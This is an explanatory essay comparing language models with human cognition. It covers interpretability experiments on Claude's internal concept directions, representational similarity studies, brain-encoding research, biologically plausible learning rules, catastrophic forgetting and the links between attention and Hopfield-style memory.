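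In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept, and that the swaps did not work merely because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

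The model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" one changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 types of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They were most reliable for countries and least for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the method doesn't find the right directions for them.

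Not everything the model does depends on these directions. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in this language | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
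| Continue the passage | None, Claude continues in Spanish |
| Check whether the passage switches language | None, Claude still notices an inserted French sentence |

Claude evidently has more than one representation of the language. It can continue the passage using representations outside the workspace, but to answer a question about the language it needs the one it can put into words. A representation of this kind is sometimes absent until a task requires it. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the active directions. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered "46", and numbers did appear among the active directions.

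Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Claude's performance on math problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, as we would expect if the written steps replace some of what the workspace normally holds.

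The results for simple recall were mixed, however. Claude became much worse at TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer to a trivia question rather than choose from several options. Producing an answer may depend more on the workspace than recognising one. Trivia questions also often identify a person or thing indirectly, so some may require an intermediate step. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an incomplete approximation of the workspace.

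A workspace of this kind lets a model use a fact more flexibly only after the model has retrieved it. If the weights lead from Cruise to Pfeiffer but not back, a prompt about Pfeiffer won't bring Cruise into the workspace, no matter how many processes could have used his name there. This fits the contrast that Lampinen and colleagues found, because the model doesn't have to retrieve a fact from its weights when the fact is in the prompt.

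### The learned direction in people

People also recall things more easily in the order they learned them. We recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found it harder to recall sequences in reverse. In one, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which led some psychologists to propose that the two use different mechanisms. Other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned in one order to the other.

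Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on a fact in one direction gave no advantage in the other, and they know of no human case as extreme. But human experiments on reciting sequences are a poor comparison for facts about people. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film can think about the name and the film together, and may wonder what else Barrington has made. In that respect, the reader is more like a model with the sentence in its prompt, and thinking about the fact in both directions may help her remember it later. The extra training sentences that Lampinen and colleagues had a model write serve a similar purpose. A fairer test would have people learn arbitrary facts in one order, with no time to think about them, and recall them in the other order much later.

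## Do the models' concepts match human concepts?

Anyone who knows that Angela Merkel is a politician has some idea of what politicians have in common with lawyers and how they differ from tractors. Psychologists measure this kind of knowledge by asking people which things are alike. Language models can answer the same questions, so researchers can compare their concepts with ours in three respects:

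- Judgments: does the model give the same answers as people?
- Geometry: do the distances between its concepts follow the same pattern?
- Computation: does it arrive at its answers by the same steps?

Nearly all the evidence is about judgments and geometry, and a match in either doesn't guarantee a match in computation.

### Finding the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, people choose which of three objects is least like the other two. Whether two of them go together depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of "tomato" and "milk", which are paired if the third object is "table" but perhaps not if it is "wine".

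Researchers use many such choices to work out a list of numbers for each object that predicts what people will choose. One way to predict a choice is to take the dot product of each pair of lists and convert the three results into probabilities with softmax. The invented values below use only two dimensions.

| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
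| Table | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a dot product of 1, and both have 0 with table. The probability that someone will pair tomato with milk, leaving table as the odd one out, is therefore 0.58. If wine replaces table, tomato and milk still have a dot product of 1, as do tomato and wine, but milk and wine have 3. The probability that someone will pair milk with wine, leaving tomato as the odd one out, is then 0.79.

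The largest data set of this kind contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Researchers needed 66 dimensions to describe the choices. According to *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), the dimensions include "animal-related", "metallic or artificial", "red", "tubular" and "decay-related or grainy".

### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the geometry of two systems' representations. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlate the two lists of distances. The table shows invented distances for three words.

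| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and tiger | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat and sofa | 7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Tiger and sofa | 9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Because the systems use different scales, researchers often compare only the order of the distances. With n pairs, and d for the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Model A ranks the three pairs as people do, so its correlation is 1. Model B swaps the last two pairs, which gives 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Despite Model B's different ranking, both models would choose the sofa as the odd one out, as people would, because cat and tiger are the closest pair in every column.

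*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) explains that RSA can compare systems as different as survey answers, activations and brain recordings because it doesn't depend on their coordinates. But if we rotate all of a model's vectors together, the distances between them stay the same, even though each neuron now does something different. RSA therefore can't establish that two systems perform the same computation.

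### How closely models match people on objects

Du and colleagues (2025) compared people with ChatGPT-3.5 and with Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments and derived 66 dimensions for each group. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to name. They closely matched the human dimensions, as well as activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. This is good evidence that the models' judgments, and the geometry behind them, are similar to people's, but it doesn't show how the models arrive at their choices.

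Other researchers used a model's activations to predict people's choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predictions from Llama 3 70B were less accurate than the ceiling of 67.67 per cent, an estimate based on how often people agree with one another. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The model differed from people most on visual dimensions. The people saw pictures, so they could consider a colour or shape that isn't clear from the object's name.

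Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined which properties of a model make it more human-like. They asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, and the researchers used its answers to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained. The table shows how each property was related to this score, first on its own and then with the other properties held constant.

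| Property | Separately | Others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Better match | Better match (strongest effect) |
| More neurons per feed-forward layer | Better match | Better match |
| More dimensions in the residual stream | Better match | Better match |
| Longer maximum prompt | Better match | Better match |
| More parameters | Better match | No clear effect |
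| More training text | Better match | No clear effect |
| More attention heads | Better match | Worse match |
| Training on images | No clear effect | Worse match |

The effect of instruction training is hard to interpret because this method only measures answers, and a model without the training may have similar concepts but be worse at answering in the required format. The result on images is also uncertain because the sample included few models trained on them. That result conflicts with other findings, including those of Du and colleagues, that training on images makes concepts more human-like.

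A more capable model isn't necessarily more human-like. GPT-5.4 scores 90.9 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but several open models with much lower scores matched people better. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and is far smaller than any of the language models, also matched people remarkably well. Much of the human map can evidently be learned from which words occur together, without anything specific to a transformer.

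### Concepts in the neurons

A model's answers to questions are indirect evidence of what it represents. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the neurons of three Pythia models. For each concept, such as "cat", the researchers collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, and identified the neurons whose activation distinguished the two sets. They measured how similar two concepts were by how many of these neurons the concepts shared.

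In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, this overlap correlated at 0.79 with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words, compared with 0.84 between people. Ordinary distances between the words' vectors in the last layer gave a correlation of at most 0.25, so the result depends heavily on the internal measure used.

The neurons also reflected categories. Of the neurons that responded to all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 per cent also responded to "animal", compared with less than 9 per cent in control comparisons. For "furniture" and its members, the figure was 70 per cent. This is evidence that the activations themselves have a human-like geometry. But texts about dogs and cats share many words, so part of the overlap may come from the sentences rather than from how the model organises its concepts.

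### Typical members, senses and feelings

Human concepts include how typical something is of its category, as well as whether it belongs. Most people, for example, would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A model that treats the two as equally typical can still classify both correctly, so a test of categories won't reveal the difference. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite research which found that models form broad categories much like ours but miss finer distinctions such as typicality. Studdiford and colleagues found that models also match people better on objects that are typical of their category than on unusual ones. However, the BERT model that Bhatia and Richie trained on people's lists of features did reproduce typicality judgments.

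On the grounding view, the largest differences should involve the senses and movement. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models have particular difficulty with these features. To test a wider range, Hong and colleagues had 20 native Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 nouns and verbs on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive.

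The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's on almost every dimension. Hong and colleagues also used RSA to compare how the ten dimensions relate to one another, and GPT-3.5 was clearly less like people than the other four models were. The dimension most distinct from the others was space in people's ratings but animacy in the models'. Models believed to be larger agreed with people more on eight dimensions, including perception and movement, but not reliably more on emotion or animacy. The researchers had to rely on outside estimates of size because OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

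So the difficulty extends beyond the senses. Larger models agreed with people more on perception, which suggests that text contains a good deal of information about how things look and sound, and that some models use it better than others. The results on emotion are harder to explain this way, since people often write about their feelings. Hong and colleagues suggest that emotional concepts depend on bodily states and personal relationships, which a model doesn't experience. However, the study compared only five models, so it could easily have missed a small effect of model size on agreement about emotion.

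### Whether concepts stay the same between tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) argued in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* that a model can resemble people in each task and still have no stable concepts, because the similarities between its concepts change with the task.

They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and measured people's concepts in three ways. Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch, 18 Americans chose which of two items was more like a third, and 10 Americans rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. They then calculated how much of the variation in one set of distances the other sets explained.

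| Tasks compared | Variation explained in people |
|---|---|
| Listing features and choosing between two items | 96% |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 84% |
| Choosing between two items and rating pairs | 72% |

People's concepts therefore stayed much the same despite differences in task, language and country. Suresh and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and versions of Google's FLAN. The models' results for each task were fairly similar to people's, but they varied more from task to task than people's did.

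The high figures for people partly reflect how easy it is to tell a lizard from a hammer, since the human data showed relatively little structure within the two groups. But the models could have used the same distinction, so this doesn't explain why they were less consistent. GPT-3 is also long out of date.

Schiekiera and colleagues offer a partial explanation from newer models. They gave eight models two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In one, the model chose from a list of 16 words the two most closely related to a given word. In the other, it produced five associations of its own. The choices matched the geometry of the model's activations much better than the free associations did. The researchers attribute this to the data, since free associations can be any word and two related words may therefore share few of them. Two tasks can thus suggest different concepts even if the model's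 internal geometry is stable. This makes inconsistent answers weaker evidence of inconsistent concepts, although people were consistent across tasks that also differed a lot.

### The same ratings with a different geometry

Bollepally and colleagues measured judgments and geometry on the same 240 sentences. They had 211 students and several models rate the sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental a sentence was. Half were ordinary examples of six types, including idioms and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). The other half were altered versions that no longer worked ("The gas is food").

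The researchers compared judgments by averaging the ratings for each type of sentence and correlating people's averages with each model's. They compared geometry by calculating the distance between each pair of sentences from their 40 ratings, then correlating people's distances with each model's. For ordinary sentences, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and its distances at 0.5 to 0.85. The small model Llama 3.2 did much worse. Its distances for sarcastic sentences had almost no correlation with people's (0.007).

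Noise may cause part of the drop from ratings to distances, because averaging over many sentences evens out errors that remain in the distances between single sentences. But noise in people's answers can't explain all of it, because when the researchers split the students into two random groups, the correlation between the groups' distances was at least 0.75. Both measures use ratings rather than activations, so the study shows a difference in how people and models organise their judgments.

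### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings might seem to offer a more direct comparison, because they measure what happens while a person understands a sentence. Most studies use what researchers call an encoding model:

1. People listen to a story while researchers record the activity of many brain regions.
2. The researchers run the transcript through a language model and save its activations.
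3. Using part of the story, they find the weighted sum of activations that best fits each region's activity.
4. They use the same weights to predict activity during the rest of the story, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

predicted activity = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an activation, and each b is a weight fitted to the brain data. The recordings contain noise, so researchers compare the result with a ceiling, such as how well other people's recordings predict the same activity.

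Language models do well on this test. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, came closer than most studies to testing computation, because they predicted brain activity from both the outputs of BERT's attention heads and its residual stream. The head outputs, which show what each word gains from its context, predicted activity in language regions about as well as the residual stream did, and generally better than grammatical labels or fixed word vectors. Heads that attend to words at different distances back in the text also predicted activity in different regions.

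People and language models may also process words in a similar order. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain signals while people listened to a 30-minute podcast, and found that the sequence of the brain's responses to a word closely matched the sequence of a model's layers (reported in HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words*).

None of this establishes that models and brains share a mechanism. Suppose a brain region responds only to how concrete a word is. The fitted weights can predict its activity from any model whose activations contain information about concreteness, even if the model doesn't use that information. The same is true of a probe. A similar order of processing is also weak evidence, because any system that works out a sentence's meaning from its words has to process the words first.

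Hong and colleagues recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. They then used word ratings from people and from language models to explain how the speaker's activity related to the listeners'. Overall, the models' ratings explained this relationship as well as the human ratings did. But the pattern across brain regions and time was different, and a classifier could distinguish the results based on human ratings from those based on each model's. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and socialness.

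### Sentences with the same words in different roles

Stories are also a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure as the brain does. Most sentences in a story contain different words, so a model can predict much of the brain's response from the words alone. In *When word order matters*, James Fodor (not the philosopher Jerry Fodor), Murawski and Suzuki (2025) therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups, using largely the same words within each group. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added or replaced details, and others swapped roles, for example by having the director bring the equipment to the cameraman.

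Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnet allows detailed images. The researchers used RSA to compare the distances between brain responses with the distances between sentence representations in several types of model. One of these, VerbNet-CN, builds a separate vector for each role in the sentence, such as who acts and who receives something. This resembles Smolensky's way of combining roles and fillers. The table shows the average correlations in the brain's language network for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same group.

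| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with brain distances |
|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors | −0.204 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 |
| Graph of who did what (AMR) | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role (VerbNet-CN) | 0.070 |

Averaging word vectors produces nearly identical representations for two sentences with swapped roles, but the brain responses to them differ. This helps explain the negative correlation. Transformers did better because they take word order into account, but their representations of such sentences were still too similar. All the correlations are small, and even the best representation explains only about half a per cent of the variation (0.070² = 0.005).

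The reviewers of *When word order matters* thought the study was rigorous but identified several problems:

- When one reviewer looked at all 5,778 pairs, including those with different words, a transformer had the highest correlation of any model. Transformers also predicted people's similarity ratings at least as well as the other models did.
- The models with explicit structure matched the visual cortex most strongly, so some of the match may come from how the sentences look on a screen. In response, Fodor and colleagues removed the pattern found in the visual cortex from the comparison. This reduced the transformers' correlations more than VerbNet-CN's.
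- Different ways of measuring distance gave positive or negative correlations for the same model. The authors accept that their results apply to a model together with a particular measure.
- People's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. The authors suspect that comparing many similar sentences side by side affected the ratings, whereas people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

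The last problem is serious, because it is unclear what a match with these brain distances means if human judgments don't match them either. The study also doesn't show that transformers fail to understand who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings agreed closely with people's, and VerbNet-CN used GPT-4 to identify the roles. Transformers can extract the roles, but the distances between their sentence vectors don't reflect them as strongly as the brain's responses appear to.

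### How much of the match comes from human text

Models learn from what people write, so we should expect their concepts to resemble ours to some extent. FastText's good results show that even simple word statistics can reproduce much of how people organise objects. Some models' training data may also have included published similarity ratings or lists of features.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication of how much structure a short text can convey. In the study, 63 people arranged 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, captions that described them. The average distances between photographs correlated at 0.78 with those between captions. Both sets of distances also predicted other people's brain responses to the photographs about equally well. But the readers already had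 experience of the things in the captions. A caption about a beach can remind a person what beaches look like, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn this from other descriptions.

If a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, a model can acquire it from our texts, much as we learn about black holes or the Roman Senate from other people. The origin of the match matters more if we want to show that people and models form concepts in the same way, because a match that also appears in simple word statistics is weak evidence for that.

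The differences are more informative, because exposure to human text doesn't explain them. Researchers could test whether they come from a lack of experience or from some other limit of the models by comparing the models with people who lack the same experience. Someone blind from birth has learned what "red" means largely from language. If a model's concept of red differs from a sighted person's but resembles a blind person's, the difference probably comes from not seeing rather than from being a transformer.

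## Do models learn and remember as people do?

People and models could arrive at similar concepts by learning in very different ways. A comparison of how they learn therefore has to examine how connections change, how quickly new knowledge displaces old, how memories are retrieved, which distinctions are learned first, and how much experience learning takes.

### Could a brain use backpropagation?

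Backpropagation passes errors back from the output to determine how each weight should change. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give three reasons why the brain seems unable to do exactly this:

- A neuron's error depends on everything that happens between it and the output. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, seems to change only in response to local signals, such as the activity of those two neurons.
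- Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. A brain would need a return connection of matching strength for every connection, and many pairs of neurons have no return connection at all.
- Real neurons send brief pulses called spikes, which makes it hard to calculate the derivatives that backpropagation needs.

Return connections may not need to match the forward ones as closely as it seems. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent the errors back through random weights, and the network still learned because its forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. Whittington and Bogacz report good results for this approach on classification tasks, but *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* still treats the need for matching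 connections as a significant limitation.

Other researchers have looked for ways to compute errors locally. One approach splits the weight change into two parts:

(target − prediction) × input = target × input − prediction × input

In the earlier example of a training step, "German" had a target of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and the second input was 2. The two parts are 1 × 2 = 2 and −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which add up to 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the connection changes by 0.16, the same as in that example. A brain could weaken the connection by the smaller amount while it makes a prediction, then strengthen it by the larger amount once it has the right answer. Each change depends only on the activity of the two connected neurons. However, the synapses would need a signal to switch them between weakening and strengthening. Whittington and Bogacz suggest that brain rhythms might provide it.

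Another approach, predictive coding, uses separate neurons to represent errors. Whittington and Bogacz's version needs no such signal, but it pairs every ordinary neuron with its own error neuron, which doesn't fit the diffuse wiring of the cortex. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model without this pairing. It has one population of neurons for errors and another for representations, learns continuously, and takes its connections between brain areas from data on the visual cortex of macaques. It closely approximates backpropagation, even across many areas. Because this is a simulation, it shows that a circuit like the cortex could learn this way, but not that the cortex does.

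There is now some experimental evidence that individual neurons receive their own teaching signals. An article from MIT explains that these are hard to find because scientists don't know how each neuron contributes to a skill such as playing the piano. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing two groups of four or five neurons and rewarding mice for controlling their activity through a brain–computer interface. The abstract of the later *Nature* paper, which Synapse Social reproduces, reports signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input. The signals were positive or negative depending on the neuron's role in the task, and interfering with them disrupted learning.

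This experiment is good evidence against the idea that mice learn such tasks only from a general reward signal sent to all neurons. According to Whittington and Bogacz, learning from a general signal is also slow and works poorly in large networks. But other methods besides backpropagation use individual signals, so the experiment can't show that the mice's brains use backpropagation.

### Why new learning erases old knowledge

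People can usually learn a new fact without forgetting related ones, but neural networks often forget them, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network scores whether an animal can fly by taking the dot product of its weights and the animal's vector. The robin's vector is (1, 0) and the penguin's is (1, 1), where the first number represents what they have in common as birds. The network has learned that robins fly and now has to learn that penguins don't.

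| Training | Weights | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penguin | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| On the penguin alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| On both, in alternation | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Training on the penguin alone lowers both weights, including the one that the robin depends on. The last row shows that the network can store both facts, but it forgets the old one because nothing in the new training corrects the damage.

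McClelland and the neuroscientists Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly demonstrated this in 1995 with Rumelhart's network of plants and animals. When they taught it about penguins alone, it lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the new facts with old ones, it learned about penguins more slowly but kept the rest.

Language models also forget old facts when they learn new ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions about other facts. After ordinary training, its score fell by 89 per cent. They then changed only a few entries in a built-in memory, choosing those the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11 per cent. Forgetting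 therefore depends heavily on whether the new facts share weights with the old ones.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In their theory of complementary learning systems, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences in patterns that overlap very little. It later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of new and old experiences, so it can pick up what they have in common. Having two systems helps explain why people with damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming new memories of events but often keep much older ones.

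Jia and colleagues compare a language model's weights to the cortex because both hold general knowledge acquired slowly. The prompt is the obvious candidate for the fast system. A model can use a fact that appears there only once, and attention keeps separate keys and values for different parts of the text, which limits interference between them.

After a conversation ends, the model keeps no trace of the prompt unless a program saves its contents. In this respect, the prompt is more like what a person can keep in mind during a conversation than a lasting memory. If nothing else stores the conversation, the model resembles a person with a damaged hippocampus, who may follow a conversation and draw on old knowledge but later remember nothing of what was said.

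Jia and colleagues therefore compare the hippocampus to external stores. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. The collection preserves information between conversations, but the slow system learns nothing from it unless someone trains the model on the material. Of the experiments described so far, the closest to replay is that of Lampinen and colleagues, who had a model write out the consequences of facts in its prompt and then trained it on them. However, the researchers decided what to store and when to train, whereas a brain has to control these processes itself.

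### Attention as memory recall

Attention retrieves information from the prompt in a way that closely resembles an older model of memory. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and can recover a whole pattern from part of it, much as a few notes can bring back a song. Quanta Magazine's *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* describes how Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov later developed versions that store more memories, and how a group led by Sepp Hochreiter connected them with attention in 2020.

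The paper by Hochreiter's group, with Hubert Ramsauer as first author, gives this rule for recall:

new q = X softmax(β Xᵀq)

Here q is the incomplete pattern, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose the network has stored (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and receives (1, 1, 1, 0), with the last number missing. Its dot products with the stored patterns are 3, 1 and 1. With β = 2, softmax gives the first pattern a weight of 0.96 and each of the others 0.02. Adding up the weighted patterns gives about (1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.93), so one step nearly restores the missing number.

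An attention head performs the same calculation if its keys and values are both the stored patterns and β is 1/√dₖ. A head's keys and values usually differ, so it can match one thing and return another, as induction heads do. The keys and values come from the current text, so the mathematics describes recall from the prompt and doesn't explain how the weights store facts.

In 2022, James Whittington and Tim Behrens modified a transformer so that it encoded memories by coordinates in a high-dimensional space instead of by their order in a sequence. According to Quanta Magazine, their model reproduced the firing patterns of grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of their location, and was mathematically equivalent to existing models of those patterns. The article even calls the hippocampus a transformer "in disguise".

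That claim is too strong, because the equivalence is between two models, one of which is a transformer that the researchers modified for the task. The equivalence is evidence that attention can do something the hippocampus is thought to do. Behrens doubted that transformers would explain how the brain processes language. Caswell Barry, a neuroscientist who praised the work, thought it was too soon to tell whether this was the most efficient way to predict one's location.

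### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Like young children, Rumelhart's network learned broad distinctions before fine ones, and in 2019 Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained why. Their theory uses singular value decomposition to split the facts in the training data into patterns across the items. A pattern that accounts for more of the facts has a greater strength, s.

Suppose a network learns about a canary, a robin, a pine and an oak. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as the canary's yellow colour. We can write these facts as a table with a 1 for each true statement and a 0 for the rest. The strengths of the patterns in the table, called its singular values, are √7 for what all four items share, √3 for the difference between animals and plants, and 1 for the differences within each pair.

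The theory applies to a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The amount of a pattern that the network has learned, a, depends on the product of weights in both layers, and its rate of growth is:

rate = 2a(s − a)/τ

The constant τ depends on the learning rate. At first a is tiny, so learning is slow. It speeds up as a grows and slows down again as a approaches s. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, give the solution for a starting value of a₀:

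a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01 and τ = 1, the network learns half of each pattern at these times:

| What the pattern captures | Strength | Time to learn half |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| How animals differ from plants | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| How the canary differs from the robin, or the pine from the oak | 1 | 2.30 |

Broad distinctions come first because they affect more facts, and every one of those facts pushes the weights in the same direction.

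Jones and McClelland tested whether a transformer also learns in this order. They trained one with a single layer and a single attention head to finish 92 sentences about eight plants and animals, such as "robin can move". It quickly learned which words can follow "can" or "has", and only later took account of which plant or animal the sentence was about. It then distinguished first plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another, as the theory predicts.

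Children sometimes assume that all animals have legs, even those with no visible legs. The model made a similar mistake about plants. The pine was the only plant in the data without leaves, but during training the model at first predicted more and more strongly that pines have leaves, because it had learned what plants have in common. It corrected this when it began to distinguish the pine from the oak.

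The transformer's embeddings for the eight items were arranged similarly to those in ten pretrained language models, with an average correlation of 0.73. But this compares only the final results, so it doesn't show that the large models learned broad distinctions first. The small model also made no real use of its feed-forward layer and hardly needed to learn where to attend, both of which matter in a full model. Even if large models follow the same order, that would be only weak evidence that they learn by the same rule as children, because the theory explains the order largely by the structure of the facts, and children and models learn about the same world.

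### How much experience each needs

Models differ from people much more clearly in how much text they need. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Jones and McClelland estimate that large models are trained on up to about 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many.

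Part of this gap exists because models learn much more than a child does. No 13-year-old could answer questions about thousands of minor politicians, chemical compounds and programming libraries. A fairer comparison would count only the text a model needs to learn what a child knows about language. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, models could train on at most 100 million words, and the winners did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

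So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn a good deal of grammar. But the winners were versions of BERT, not next-word predictors, and the rules allowed unlimited passes through the same text. The tests focused on grammar and sentence comprehension rather than knowledge of the world. For facts, repetition seems to matter a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to see each fact more than 100 times to reach their full capacity, whereas people often remember a striking fact after hearing it once.

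Comparing children and models by word count leaves out most of a child's experience. A child who hears "dog" may be looking at one, and can point at it, chase it or ask what it is called. A brain also starts with a structure shaped by evolution, while a model's weights start random. To find out whether the brain's learning rule is itself more efficient, we would need to separate its effect from these advantages. Training models on video and sound recorded from a child's point of view would be one way to start.

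### Specialists and generalists in the mouse brain

Researchers disagree about whether single neurons in a language model have readable meanings, and neuroscientists have a similar dispute about neurons in the brain. Some neuroscientists think most neurons have a specialised function, such as responding to movement in one direction, while others think most respond to a mixture of things.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, examined recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice earned water by turning a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, including which side the image appeared on, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They then checked whether the neurons in each region fell into more distinct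 groups than random data with the same averages and correlations.

They found such groups only in a few regions, all of them primary sensory areas, which are the first parts of the cortex to process sights, sounds or touch. Elsewhere, most neurons responded to their own mixture of variables. *Nature* published the study in 2026. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior researchers, says that specialised neurons "are the exceptions".

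A neuron that responds to a combination of features can help later neurons distinguish inputs. Suppose one neuron is active for red shapes and another for circles, and a later neuron has to respond to red circles and black squares but not to red squares or black circles. No weighted sum of the first two neurons can separate these cases. If their weights are a and b, the shapes that should activate the later neuron give sums of a + b and 0, and the others give a and b. Each pair of sums adds up to a + b, so the first two sums can't both be larger than the other two. Adding a third neuron that is active only for red circles makes the separation possible. With weights of −1 for each of the first two neurons and 2 for the third, the sum is 0 for the shapes that should activate the later neuron and −1 for the others.

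Posani and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a region's activity could make more than 90 per cent of the possible distinctions of this kind between the tested conditions. This fits Fusi's explanation that mixed responses let the brain reuse the same activity for many tasks. The usual explanation of superposition in language models is a shortage of neurons, so neurons in mice and models could look similar for different reasons.

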